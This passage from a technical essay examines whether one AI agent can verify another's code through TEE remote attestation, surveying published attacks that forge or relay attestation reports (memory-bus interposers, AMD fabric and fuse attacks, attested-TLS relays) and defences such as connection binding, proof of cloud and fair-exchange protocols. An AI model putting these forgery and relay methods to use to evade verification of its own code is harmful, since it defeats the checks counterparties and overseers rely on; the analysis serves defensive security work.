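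The proposal leaves gaps for Alice. It mentions prompts and tools only as things attestation might cover in future, though changing the prompt can turn a cooperator into a defector. If Bob's agent calls a model through another company's cloud service, he may have no weights to hash, and the token would contain a model name for Alice to check against a statement from that company. Other fields record the training data or how long the agent keeps information. Alice has to trust the signer for these fields, because a chip can hash a model file but can't verify what data the model was trained on.

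The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force. No working group backed the February 2026 version, which was valid until 27 August. An earlier draft on attesting what agents can do, *Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Huang, 2025), expired in December 2025. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) instead proposes a signed receipt for a model's answer, containing the model's identity and hashes of the input and output. Such a receipt is closer to what Alice wants, because she cares about one move in one game.

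### Services already in use

Companies already use remote attestation without waiting for a standard. Gloria Z describes AI services from Apple, WhatsApp, Google and a smaller company, Tinfoil, that use TEEs to process users' requests without letting the operator see them. Like Alice, the user's app requests an attestation report, checks it, and opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE. The companies also publish source code or list their software releases in a public transparency log. The log makes it hard to give one user a version with a back door, because the app can refuse any version that isn't listed.

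In Tinfoil's design, the measurement covers more than the software present at launch. The measured image includes a small program that runs first and commits to a configuration file. This program enforces the file's requirements, obtains reports from the attached GPUs, and adds the results to the report that the hardware signs. Someone who has checked the image therefore knows what it will accept later.

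It is difficult to make the measurement cover everything that affects a program's behavior. When the security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's design, it heavily emphasized gaps in the measurement. Gloria Z considers such gaps perhaps the most likely way for these systems to fail, and lists feature flags, environment variables and launch arguments among the things that need to be measured because they can change how software behaves. If Bob's program reads a setting called "mode" when it starts, and the measurement leaves that setting out, he can change it from "match" to "defect" and Alice will receive the same valid report.

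## What must be trusted in the hardware, and how has that trust been broken?

Suppose the measurement covers everything that can change how Bob's program behaves, and Alice has traced it back to source code she trusts. She still depends on the hardware and on the company that made it. Bob's report proves what she wants only if all of these assumptions hold:

- The vendor keeps its root keys secret and uses them only to certify keys inside genuine chips.
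- The firmware measures the program and signs the report correctly.
- The program's memory is private, so nobody else can read it, and current, so a read returns the value last written.
- Nobody has tampered with the circuit board around the chip.
- Nobody can forge the signatures.

The matching program's text is public, but its memory must stay private because it holds the key used to sign the program's move. If Bob could read that key, he could sign "defect" himself.

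These assumptions have failed repeatedly. The Foreshadow (2018) and SGAxe (2020) attacks extracted attestation keys from Intel SGX machines using only software. The attacks of 2025 and 2026 affect the server chips that companies now use for confidential computing.

Most of the newer attacks require control of the server's software, and some also require brief physical access to its hardware. In a cloud data centre, the attacker would be a rogue provider or technician. Alice's situation is harder because Bob usually owns the machine that produces the evidence about him. He can replace its firmware, open its case and take as long as he likes. He also chooses which machine to use, so Alice's security depends on the weakest chip whose reports she accepts.

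### Why server memory can be out of date

A TEE keeps most of its data in ordinary memory modules outside the processor, and the processor encrypts the data before sending it there. Intel's first SGX chips, made for PCs, could also detect when someone had replaced encrypted data with an older copy. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* that server chips lost this protection when TEEs moved to larger memories. Intel wanted to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

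To detect old data, the processor needs a record of the latest version of every block, such as a counter that increases with each write. A terabyte contains about 17 billion 64-byte blocks, and an 8-byte counter for each would take up an eighth of the memory, far more than fits inside the processor. The counters would have to be stored in the same exposed modules, so they would need protection too. A tree can protect them, with each entry protecting eight below it and the top entry kept inside the chip. Such a tree needs about 8 levels for 512 megabytes and 12 for a terabyte, and the processor may have to check several levels each time it reads from memory.

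Without counters, encryption also hides less. If the processor mixed a new counter value into every encryption, the same data would look different each time. Server chips mix in only the memory address:

ciphertext = Encrypt(key, address, data)

The same data therefore encrypts to different values at different addresses, but always to the same value at the same address. If a program writes "cooperate", "defect" and "cooperate" to one location, someone watching the memory sees X, Y and X. They cannot decrypt X, but they know that the first and third writes were equal. If they know from the program's code what it wrote first, they also know what it wrote third.

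### Attacks on the memory bus

An attacker can watch or change the traffic between processor and memory by inserting an interposer, a small circuit board, between the processor and a memory module. *WireTap* (2025) used an interposer that only observed traffic to recover an attestation key from an SGX server with DDR4 memory, the older of the two types now common in servers. *TEE.fail* (2025) describes the principle of the attack as building a dictionary that translates ciphertext into plaintext.

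Chuang and colleagues then did the same with the newer DDR5 memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but they built theirs for less than $1,000 with parts from second-hand marketplaces. Their target was a key that makes ECDSA signatures, the most common kind on attestation reports. To sign a message with hash h, the signer picks a new secret number k, derives a public number r from it, and computes

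s = (h + r·d) / k (mod n)

where d is the private key and n is a fixed public number. The signature consists of r and s. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can rearrange the equation and compute the private key:

d = (s·k − h) / r (mod n)

The signing program processes k a few bits at a time, and those bits determine which entry it reads from a table in memory. The same data at the same address encrypts to the same ciphertext, so the researchers could recognise the encrypted entries, piece together k and compute d.

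The stolen key belonged to an Intel-signed enclave that certifies the attestation keys of both SGX and TDX. The machine was fully patched and passed Intel's own checks as up to date. With that key, the researchers could certify their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report they liked, without a TEE. Bob could use the same method to sign a report for the matching program while running the defector on a laptop.

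The researchers also tested services that people use. They got a language-model application with no TEE protection to pass NVIDIA's attestation for confidential computing, partly by presenting another computer's GPU report (a relay attack). They also recovered signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors, the latest generation they tested. AMD had added ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory but doesn't stop someone with a probe on the memory bus. *Heracles* (2025), a software-only attack, exploits the same weakness in AMD's encryption by having the chip move encrypted pages and re-encrypt them at new addresses.

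Other interposers change the traffic. Battering RAM, also from 2025, cost about $50 and redirected the processor's reads and writes to other addresses. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), this redirection worked only on DDR4, because DDR5 formats its commands differently.

De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, attacked DDR5 in another way, with an interposer that makes selected writes disappear without the processor detecting an error. The old data stays in memory and still decrypts correctly. The parts cost $159 per device in a batch of ten, excluding labour and research. The attacker needs to visit the machine once to install the device and can do the rest in software.

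In one demonstration, the attacker forges a report about his own virtual machine, which is what Bob would want to do. Suppose Bob starts the defector under Intel TDX. Intel's firmware measures it correctly and stores the measurement in encrypted memory. Later, the firmware prepares a new page table, which controls what memory a virtual machine can reach, by writing empty entries to it. The interposer drops those writes, so the table keeps old entries that Bob arranged beforehand. These entries give his virtual machine access to its own stored measurement, and he overwrites it with the matching program's measurement.

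The report Alice then receives passes every check from the previous section. An optional TDX mode with stronger memory protection does not prevent this forgery, because the stored measurement is encrypted with the key of Bob's own virtual machine.

### Attacks through AMD's internal network

Bob may be able to attack the processor without opening the case. AMD builds its server processors from several small chips, linked by an internal network called the Infinity Fabric. The security processor, which measures programs and signs reports, uses this network to reach main memory. In AMD's threat model, both the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine, are untrusted, but *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* points out that both can change the network's settings. If they redirect the security processor's writes, the protections it sets up may never take effect.

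The main target has been the reverse map table, which records the owner of each page of memory and what that owner may do with it. The security processor fills in this table when SEV-SNP starts, and the hardware checks it on every memory access. *RMPocalypse* (2025) showed that one unauthorised write to the table was enough to break SEV-SNP on all three generations of processors that supported it.

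In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde used a modified BIOS to redirect the security processor's initial writes. The table could then no longer keep the hypervisor out, which let them forge attestation reports. *Mior* (2026) reaches a similar result through a separate flaw. The researchers believed the security processor reads its values back to check them, so they redirected its traffic to a graphics card they controlled, which could return the values it had received. *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in one test they copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, whose attestation reports then described the harmless program.

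*BREAKFAST*, by Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, describes attacks that require control of the hypervisor but not of the BIOS. The processor blocks the hypervisor from writing to certain control registers. The attacks gave those registers addresses that overlapped with ordinary memory, then made the security processor perform a routine operation on that memory. The security processor has the highest privileges on the chip, so its write to the registers succeeded. The attacks forged attestation and switched on debug mode. They worked every time and took between 1 and 25 milliseconds.

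Bob can also send Alice a genuine report on the matching program and then change that program. Processor cores keep recently used data in caches and may copy it to main memory later. Schlüter and Shinde, in *STALEUS*, found a setting that makes the security processor ignore the caches and use old data from main memory. They used it to switch on debug mode in a virtual machine that had already passed attestation, and inserted their own code.

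Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026), in *StackWarp*, also interfered with a running virtual machine. They logged in without a valid password by shifting a pointer that the program uses to keep track of its work. A similar attack might make the matching program skip its comparison. *SKYFALL*, made public in the same week as Mior, instead reads data left behind in the processor's cache. In a test, the researchers recovered a disk-encryption key. The same method could expose the key that signs the matching program's move.

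AMD treats attacks by malicious software as its responsibility. It has assigned public vulnerability numbers to Fabricked, BreakFAST, Staleus and Skyfall, and has issued or scheduled firmware fixes for several of them. But AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* rates Fabricked only 5.9 out of 10 for severity. The scoring system gives lower scores to attacks that require administrator privileges, which Bob has from the start.

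A cloud provider has good reason to install fixes because it has customers to protect, but Bob may prefer to keep the flaw, so Alice has to check his firmware version. A flaw can also be published before it is fully fixed. When The Hacker News reported on Mior on 13 November 2026, AMD had already listed new firmware for the security processor but did not plan to give server makers the full platform update until December.

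### Stealing the root secret

SEV-SNP chips use a chain of hashes to stop old firmware from passing as new. Each chip has a root secret, which serves as the seed for version 255, the highest possible. It computes the seed for each lower version by hashing the one above:

seed(v − 1) = Hash(seed(v))

The firmware gets only the seed for its own version and derives its signing key from it. Someone who breaks version 3 can hash its seed to get the seeds for versions 2 and 1, but can't reverse the hash to get the seed for version 4. Alice can therefore reject version 3 and still trust version 4, as long as nobody learns the root secret.

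Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted it from EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. Their first attack, MilanLaunchy, rolls the security processor back to old firmware and runs the attacker's code on it. AMD cannot repair the flaw because it lies in permanent code on the chip. On its own, the attack reveals only the seed for the lowest version, because the chain of hashes protects the seeds for higher versions.

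Their second attack, BadFuse, gets around the chain. The chip stores its root secret in fuses that each hold one bit. Blowing a fuse permanently changes its bit from 0 to 1. AMD blocked the firmware from reading these fuses but not from blowing them. Blowing a fuse changes the keys derived from the secret only if its bit was 0, so an attacker can find the secret one bit at a time. With the secret, the attacker can forge reports for any firmware version, including versions AMD has not released. Shen and Qin carried out the attack in software, without opening the server.

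AMD replied that its internal expert saw no need for action, because BadFuse depends on MilanLaunchy, which exploits a flaw that AMD had already disclosed. That shouldn't reassure Alice, because no patch can remove MilanLaunchy from Milan chips. Demanding a newer version doesn't help either, since the attacker can sign for every version. It is safest for her to reject all reports from Milan chips. AMD's later Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips block MilanLaunchy with an additional check.

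AMD has also disclosed an error in signature checking that could let an administrator load malicious microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out its instructions. The affected products include several generations of EPYC chips, and AMD has released updates.

None of these attacks compromised the vendors' own root keys. If AMD or Intel certified a key held outside a chip, by mistake or under government pressure, the key's owner could sign reports that passed all of Alice's checks. The risk is remote for two strangers playing for small sums, but greater if one player is a government that can pressure the vendor.

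### Attacks that the vendors leave out

The table compares the main attacks. "Software control" means control of the hypervisor, and all the AMD entries refer to SEV-SNP.

| Attack | Target | Access needed | Extra equipment | Forged report? | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Physical and software control | Under $1,000 | Yes | Out of scope |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD with DDR4 | Physical and software control | About $50 | Yes, on AMD | Out of scope |
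| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD with DDR5 | Physical and software control | Under $1,000 | Yes, on Intel | Out of scope |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD with DDR5 | Brief physical access, software control | $159 | Yes, on TDX | Researchers notified both vendors in advance |
| Fabricked | AMD Zen 5 | BIOS and software control | None | Yes | Firmware fix |
| BreakFAST | AMD Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Software control | None | Yes | Firmware fix |
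| Staleus | AMD Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Software control | None | No, it altered an attested program | Acknowledged the flaw |
| Mior (2026) | AMD Zen 5; possibly Zen 3 and Zen 4 | BIOS and software control | A device such as a graphics card | Yes | Firmware fix |
| BadFuse (2026) | AMD EPYC Milan | BIOS and software control | None | Yes, for any firmware version | No action |

Intel and AMD both consider physical attacks on the memory bus out of scope. Intel's notice on TEE.fail says the new research does not change this view. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation because such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* takes the same position on a related attack.

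The vendors' position is reasonable for the customers they had in mind. A bank that rents a confidential virtual machine from a large cloud company wants protection from malicious software and can rely on the company's guards, cameras and locked racks to keep strangers away from the hardware. But De Meulemeester and colleagues warn that an employee could still install an interposer, or someone could plant one before the hardware is delivered.

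The position fails if Bob keeps the server at home. He needs no accomplice and has no guards to get past, and nobody will inspect the machine afterwards. If Alice treats his report as proof, she is relying on the chip to resist him, which Intel and AMD have expressly declined to guarantee. Chuang and colleagues found the same mistake in blockchain projects, some of which let anyone join with a machine located anywhere, provided it can produce a valid report.

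Vendors sometimes fix attacks that their threat models exclude. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that requires physical access and falls outside AMD's threat model, but AMD still released fixes in December 2025. The weakness in memory encryption is harder to fix. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the encryption hardware in current processors. They expect interposers to remain a threat for the foreseeable future.

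For now, the practical defence is to control where the machine is. Chuang and colleagues report that some blockchain projects have begun to check that a server is in a secure cloud data centre, or to accept only particular processors known to be in safe places. Alice could likewise require Bob to rent from a provider that neither of them controls. She would then have to trust the chip, the provider's staff and the provider's statement of where the processor is. But Bob would have to corrupt somebody at the provider, which is riskier for him than opening his own server, and whether he would try depends on how much he could gain.

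### The future of the signatures

Nearly all the attacks above steal a key or trick a chip into signing a false report. A mathematical break of the signature scheme would be worse, because anyone could then compute a chip's private key from its public key, and Bob could forge a report without owning a TEE.

Shen and Qin note that SEV-SNP chips sign with ECDSA, which relies on the mathematics of elliptic curves. Attestation reports from Intel, NVIDIA and AWS also use it. The official warnings of December 2026 named no algorithms, so the public cannot tell whether they concern ECDSA. Websites and software updates also depend on ECDSA, so the US agencies are unlikely to have played down the immediate threat if forging its signatures had become easy. This is weak evidence that forgery remains hard, and it doesn't rule out an attack that takes great resources or affects only some implementations.

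A later break would do little harm to a game that Alice and Bob have already finished. Bob's report must include her nonce, so to cheat he would have to forge the signature before she moves. But a report she keeps as evidence for a later dispute would lose its value once anyone could have forged it.

ECDSA will fail if someone builds a large enough quantum computer. In 2024 the US standards agency NIST approved a replacement, ML-DSA, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Caliptra, an open design for a hardware root of trust that AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA support, added ML-DSA in its second version. Servers with older designs do not benefit, and SEV-SNP reports still carried ECDSA signatures when Shen and Qin described them in May 2026.

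AMD might be able to switch existing chips to ML-DSA signatures through a firmware update, by deriving a new kind of key from the same seed and certifying it. It would also need a new report format, because the smallest ML-DSA signature takes 2,420 bytes and the signature field in a SEV-SNP report holds only 512.

The firmware check is harder to replace. Shen and Qin found that Milan's permanent code verifies firmware with RSA, an older signature scheme that a large quantum computer would also break. An attacker who could forge RSA signatures could obtain the root secret by loading malicious firmware labelled with the highest version number. Post-quantum signatures on the reports would not help, because the attacker could derive the signing keys from that secret too.

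## How can a genuine attestation vouch for the wrong machine?

Bob can cheat without forging an attestation report by presenting a genuine one that describes somebody else's machine. A valid report proves that some genuine chip is running the matching program, but not that the agent Alice is playing against runs on that chip.

The relay attack mentioned earlier exploits this gap, and it is easiest when the report covers only a nonce. Suppose Bob runs the defector on an ordinary laptop, while Carol, who has no part in the game, runs the matching program in a TEE on her server and lets anyone connect to it. Bob forwards Alice's nonce to Carol's enclave as if it were his own challenge and passes the report back to Alice. Carol's machine works as designed and every check succeeds, so Alice's program cooperates while Bob's laptop defects. Bob could also do this without Carol by renting a TEE for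 a few minutes.

### The cuckoo attack

Parno's *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (2008) describes a "cuckoo attack" against the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores hashes of the software a computer loads and signs them on request. A user sends a challenge to the computer in front of her to check that it is clean. Malware on it forwards the challenge to a second computer, which the attacker owns, and returns the answer from that computer's TPM. Reassured, she types her password into the infected machine.

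Parno wrote out the user's reasoning in formal logic and derived the contradiction that the same computer was both trusted and untrusted. The mistake was the rule that a computer contains whichever TPM it reports containing.

Timing the reply does not solve the problem. In principle, a distant chip should take longer to answer, but light could circle the Earth about four times while an average TPM of the day computed a signature. Today's chips are still too slow for timing to work. Sardar (2026), in *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation*, quotes a developer who measured the time to open a connection and receive a report as about 140 milliseconds on SEV-SNP, long enough for light to circle the Earth once, and 1,020 milliseconds on TDX.

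Disconnecting the computer from the network doesn't stop the attack either. The attacker owns the second TPM, so he can extract its key and give it to the malware, which can then imitate the chip offline. Parno concluded that the user needs either a direct wire to the chip or a trustworthy source for its public key, such as a barcode the manufacturer puts on the case. Alice is nowhere near Bob's machine, so she can't photograph a barcode on its case.

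### Attestation and the encrypted connection

The closest substitute for a direct wire between distant parties is an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE. Engineers usually build one from TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic. A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the client and server agree on keys and the server proves its identity. Attested TLS adds an attestation report.

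Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, sort the designs by when the chip signs the report:

- **Before the handshake.** The report may be out of date, and the known attacks are replay and diversion.
- **During the handshake.** The report can be fresh, but diversion and relay attacks are known.
- **After the handshake.** They knew of no attacks in March 2026.

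In a diversion attack, the attacker redirects a client to a different server from the intended one. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) traced the problem to designs that send the attestation report in place of the server's usual certificate. The client can then check what software the server runs but not whose server it is. If a thousand machines run the same software, an attacker who breaks into one of them can redirect every client's connections to it. Alice has the same problem, because any number of strangers may run the matching program and its measurement does not identify Bob.

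Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet studied relays using ProVerif, a tool that searches a model of a protocol for attacks by someone who controls the network but cannot break the cryptography. They also considered an attacker who has the private key the server uses to sign its part of the handshake.

During the handshake, the client sends a value g^x and the server sends g^y, keeping x and y secret. Each can then compute g^xy, which an eavesdropper cannot. From this shared secret they derive further keys:

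handshake key = F₁(g^xy, messages up to the server's first reply)

application key = F₂(g^xy, all messages up to the end of the server's handshake)

The application key protects the data that follows, such as Alice's move. A report that depends on these values belongs to one connection, so Bob can't present it in another. *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697 of CVSS 7.5)* (Sardar, 2026) gives test results for seven choices of what to include in the report, and for a fix it proposes. The "early exporter" in the table is a value that both sides derive from the client's opening message.

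| What the report includes | Who has used it | Tied to g^xy? | Tied to handshake key? | Tied to application key? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client's ordinary TLS nonce | Meta, in its original design | No | No | No |
| Separate attestation nonce | – | No | No | No |
| Early exporter | – | Yes | No | No |
| Server's public key | – | No | No | No |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | – | Yes | No | No |
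| Attestation nonce and public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems, an industry proof of concept, Meta's updated specification | No | No | No |
| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | An IETF draft, since withdrawn | Yes | No | No |
| The researchers' fix, which changes a handshake message | – | Yes | Yes | No |

Sardar doubts that any design can tie the report to the application key during the handshake without further assumptions. Judging by the formulas, the reason seems to be that the application key depends on every message in the server's handshake, including the one that carries the report, so the report would have to contain a value computed from the report itself.

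### How serious the flaw is

Alice uses the same procedure as Cocos AI, in which the report covers her nonce and the enclave's public key. This is stronger than covering only the nonce. Bob can relay a nonce-only report without stealing anything, as he did with Carol's enclave, but if the report also covers a public key, he needs the matching private key to complete the handshake with Alice himself.

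In *TLS and TEEs*, Cocos AI's reply, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina acknowledge the attack but note that their protocol is secure if the private key never leaves the TEE. Their software also makes a new key for every connection, so an attacker has to extract the key during a single handshake. They concede that a design should not depend entirely on one assumption.

The assumption can fail even if nobody breaks into the TEE, because the chip does not check how the software made its key. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) note in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* that some AMD Zen 5 processors could return poor random numbers while signalling success. An attacker might be able to guess a key made from such numbers.

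Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The flaw in Cocos AI's software, CVE-2026-33697, has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, compared with 5.9 for Fabricked. The scores exaggerate the difference, because an attacker must first extract the key to exploit the Cocos AI flaw. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists physical access and side channels among the ways to do this, so Bob would begin with an attack much like those in the previous section.

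Other vendors responded more slowly. The researchers first disclosed the flaw in October 2025, and Cocos AI acknowledged it publicly in February 2026. In July, the maintainers of the industry proof of concept archived it, the IETF draft was withdrawn, and Edgeless Systems published an advisory. In September, the vendor Privasys switched to performing attestation after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues still considered the products of Edgeless Systems and Meta vulnerable that month, and their timeline lists no acknowledgement from Meta. Trail of Bits had audited Meta's design without formal methods and missed the relay attack.

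Ordinary bugs can be worse than the design flaw. In August, Cocos AI disclosed that its software could accept a SEV-SNP report whose data field was empty. Such a report isn't bound to any key or nonce, so Bob could presumably relay it without stealing anything.

### Attestation after the handshake

In the design with no known attack, the client and server complete a TLS handshake and then exchange the report over that connection. The report includes a value that both ends derive from the connection's secrets. If Bob places himself between Alice and Carol's enclave, he has a separate connection to each, with different secrets. The enclave's report then contains the value for its connection to Bob, and Alice rejects it because it doesn't match the value for hers. A stolen signing key does not help Bob, because an honest enclave requests reports only for its own connections.

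Google and Microsoft already use attestation after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues still recommended it in September 2026 without listing any attack against it, but nobody had proved it secure when Sardar (2026) asked for help with the formal analysis in March. Users of this method must also send nothing sensitive until they have checked the report. Some engineers still prefer to attest during the handshake, and IETF's *Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (2026) is meant to prevent relays that way. Sardar and colleagues object that the report in that design is not tied to any shared secret.

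*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TLSLatch, a version that works with existing applications. TLSLatch attests that the server's g^y for the current connection came from inside the TEE, and it holds back the client's data until the check succeeds. Bob would then need the secret y for that connection, so a stolen long-term key would not be enough.

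Even so, Bob may be able to read the memory of an enclave on his own server. He could then take the keys of a live connection after the check and send "defect" over it. Tying the report to the connection limits what he can do with a stolen key, but it can't protect an enclave whose memory he can read.

### Having the enclave sign the move

If Alice accepts only a move signed with the key in the report, Bob can still relay messages between her and Carol's enclave or withhold the answer, but he cannot change "cooperate" to "defect". The signed message should include Alice's nonce and the names of both players, or Bob could reuse a move from another game.

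Alice still has to make sure that the signed move takes effect. Cooperating means giving her 3, and a signature made on Carol's server does not move Bob's money. Bob could agree in advance to be bound by the enclave's moves by signing its public key, which would also deal with diversion to a stranger's copy. Better still, the enclave could hold the only key to the account that pays the 3. Bob would then gain nothing by relaying to Carol's enclave, because it couldn't make the payment.

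### Proof of cloud

The previous section suggested that Bob rent his server from a provider that neither player controls. Alice then needs evidence that he did, which an ordinary attestation report may not contain. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, explains that Google published the firmware for its confidential virtual machines but did not sign a statement of which chips it owned. The employee could therefore run that firmware in a basement and get a TDX report that looked as if it came from Google. Microsoft's and Amazon's reports did carry the provider's signature.

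"Proof of cloud" is a general name for evidence that a particular provider has a particular chip. It is close to one of Parno's remedies, in which a trusted person confirms which chip is in which computer. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes a simple version. Every server chip with a TEE has a unique identifier. The provider reads the identifier and signs a certificate for it, which the provider can revoke if it sells the machine. Alice checks Bob's report as usual and then compares the chip's identifier with the one in the provider's certificate. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in tests.

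Intel has a similar scheme for its own chips, and AMD can issue special signing keys to cloud companies. The Proof of Cloud Alliance instead keeps a shared registry, and its members add machines by majority vote. According to the forum post, the alliance still relied on human witnesses to verify each chip and had not yet started its planned cryptographic checks and continuous monitoring.

A provider's certificate does not by itself stop a relay. If Carol's server is in the provider's data centre, her chip has a valid certificate, and Bob can forward both it and her report. Alice still has to tie the report to the connection or the move. Sakurai argues that the two measures support each other, because the private key behind a well-designed connection should leak only through a physical attack, which the provider's guards are there to prevent.

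### When Bob has an attestation key

With an extracted attestation key, Bob doesn't need a relay, because he can forge a report that includes whatever value his connection to Alice requires. Gu and colleagues assume that nobody can forge a report, so their system offers no protection against this attack. The table shows how well each remedy works as Bob acquires more keys.

| Remedy | Bob has no stolen keys | Bob has the enclave's signing key | Bob has an attestation key from his own chip |
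|---|---|---|---|
| Nonce in the report | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Enclave's public key in the report, and moves signed with it | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Report tied to the connection's secrets | Works | No known relay | Fails |
| Provider's certificate for the chip, alone | Fails | Fails | Exposes the forged report, but not a relayed one |
| Provider's certificate and a report tied to the connection | Works | No known relay | Works, if the provider's own chips are sound |

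The stolen key doesn't compromise the provider's certificate, which depends on a different key. Bob can write any identifier in a forged report, but the manufacturer's certificate links the stolen key to the chip it came from. That chip is in Bob's house and not on the provider's list. Alice should therefore take the identifier from the manufacturer's certificate, or at least check that it matches the one in the report.

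This protection fails if Bob gets a key from a chip that the provider has certified. Sakurai excludes attackers with physical access to the provider's machines and makes the provider responsible for guarding those machines and checking its hardware suppliers. Someone could extract a chip's key before selling the server to the provider, so Sakurai suggests resetting data like this key when a machine arrives.

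Bob may not need physical access if he rents an entire server rather than one virtual machine. He would then control the hypervisor, which is enough for some of the attacks on AMD chips. Alice should ask for evidence that the provider runs the hypervisor, because the chip's certificate doesn't show who runs it.

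## How would two attested agents cooperate, and must they be identical?

Suppose the chips work as designed, the measurement covers everything that can change a program's behaviour, and each report belongs to the connection that carries it. Alice has been checking Bob so far, but Bob needs the same evidence about her, so each program has to attest to the other. Engineers call this mutual attestation.

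### The protocol

As suggested earlier, each program holds the only key to the account that pays the 3, so cooperating means signing a payment. The steps below adapt a test system from Imamura's *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026). That system used software stand-ins for the security chips, so it demonstrates the exchange of messages but not the hardware's security.

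1. Each program makes a key pair and a nonce, and sends the other its public key and nonce. From the keys, both compute a shared secret and derive a value v from it.
2. Bob's program asks its chip for a report whose data field contains Hash(Alice's nonce || Bob's key || Alice's key || v). Alice's program does the same with the roles reversed.
3. The programs exchange reports. Each checks the other's certificates, firmware version, settings and data field.
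4. Each compares the other's measurement with its own.
5. If everything matches, each signs a payment of 3 that names both players and includes both nonces. Otherwise it defects.

In step 4, the matching program needs its own measurement. It can't contain that value, because writing the hash into the program would change the hash. It requests a report on itself and reads the measurement from that.

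*InterSAGE* also lets agents attest to each other directly. A mediating service can coordinate the exchange instead, but then both principals have to trust it.

The table shows what Bob can gain by departing from the protocol.

| What Bob does | What Alice's program does | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the matching program and follows the protocol | Cooperates | 3 | 3 |
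| Runs other code | Defects | At least 1 | At most 1 |
| Withholds his report | Defects after a time limit | 1 | 1 |
| Receives Alice's payment and then cuts the connection | Has already cooperated | 0 | 4 |

The protocol therefore deals with different code and missing reports, but not with a player who stops halfway.

### Stopping halfway

Bob's program can be genuine and sign the payment it owes, but Bob controls his server's network connection. He can wait for Alice's payment to arrive, then unplug the cable before his program's payment leaves.

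Alice's program could encrypt its payment so that only Bob's enclave can read it, and the enclave could withhold it from Bob until Alice's program confirms receiving his. But Bob can interfere with the confirmation, and adding more confirmations only moves the problem to the last one. Avoine, Gärtner and colleagues proved in *Gracefully Degrading Fair Exchange with Security Modules* that, even when every machine contains a tamper-proof module, no algorithm can guarantee a fair exchange if half of the machines' owners may be dishonest, which with two players means just one.

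Their remedy is to hide from the owners when the real agreement takes place. The modules first exchange the items without releasing them. They then send dummy messages for a secret, random number of rounds before running the real agreement, whose messages look the same from outside. If Bob blocks a dummy message, both modules abort. If there can be at most κ dummy rounds, where κ is even, the best distribution for choosing the number of rounds limits the chance of an unfair exchange to 2/(κ + 2). With κ = 98, that chance is 2 per cent, and the modules run an average of 49 dummy rounds.

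A low chance of success doesn't necessarily deter Bob. He can follow the protocol until the last round in which the agreement could begin. If the exchange has finished by then, he gets 3. If it hasn't, he knows the agreement must begin in this round, so he cuts the connection and gets 4. This gains him 0.02 on average at no risk.

This game would work better without a fixed last round. Suppose the modules end the dummy phase with a probability of 10 per cent in each round. Whichever round Bob stops in, he succeeds about 19 per cent of the time, because the agreement has two vulnerable rounds. Otherwise, both players defect. His expected payoff from stopping is then about 1.6, compared with 3 from letting the exchange finish.

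Pass, Shi and Tramèr, in *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors*, use trusted clocks instead. Both enclaves receive what they need early on but are set to release it only in the very distant future. They then take turns sending acknowledgements, each of which halves the receiver's waiting time. If Bob cuts the connection when his enclave is due to release Alice's payment in an hour, Alice's enclave releases Bob's payment within about two hours. If he cuts it near the start, both wait so long that neither is paid in practice. Both players need a processor with a trusted clock because, as the paper also proves, one such processor is not enough for fair exchange in general.

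A neutral party could also wait until it has received both payments before passing either one on. Bob would gain nothing by leaving early, but he and Alice would have to find someone they both trust.

### Programs that contain each other's hashes

Alice and Bob may want different programs to cooperate. Perhaps she wrote a negotiator for a buyer and he wrote one for a seller, and each has read the other's code and likes it. Their measurements differ, so comparing them for equality fails. The obvious solution is for each program to contain the other's measurement:

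m_A = Hash(code_A || m_B)

m_B = Hash(code_B || m_A)

But Alice can't finish her program until she knows m_B, and Bob can't finish his until he knows m_A. Any change to one value changes the other, and nobody can feasibly find two values that satisfy both equations. *MAGE* (Chen and Zhang, 2020) compares this to a deadlock, in which each side waits for the other.

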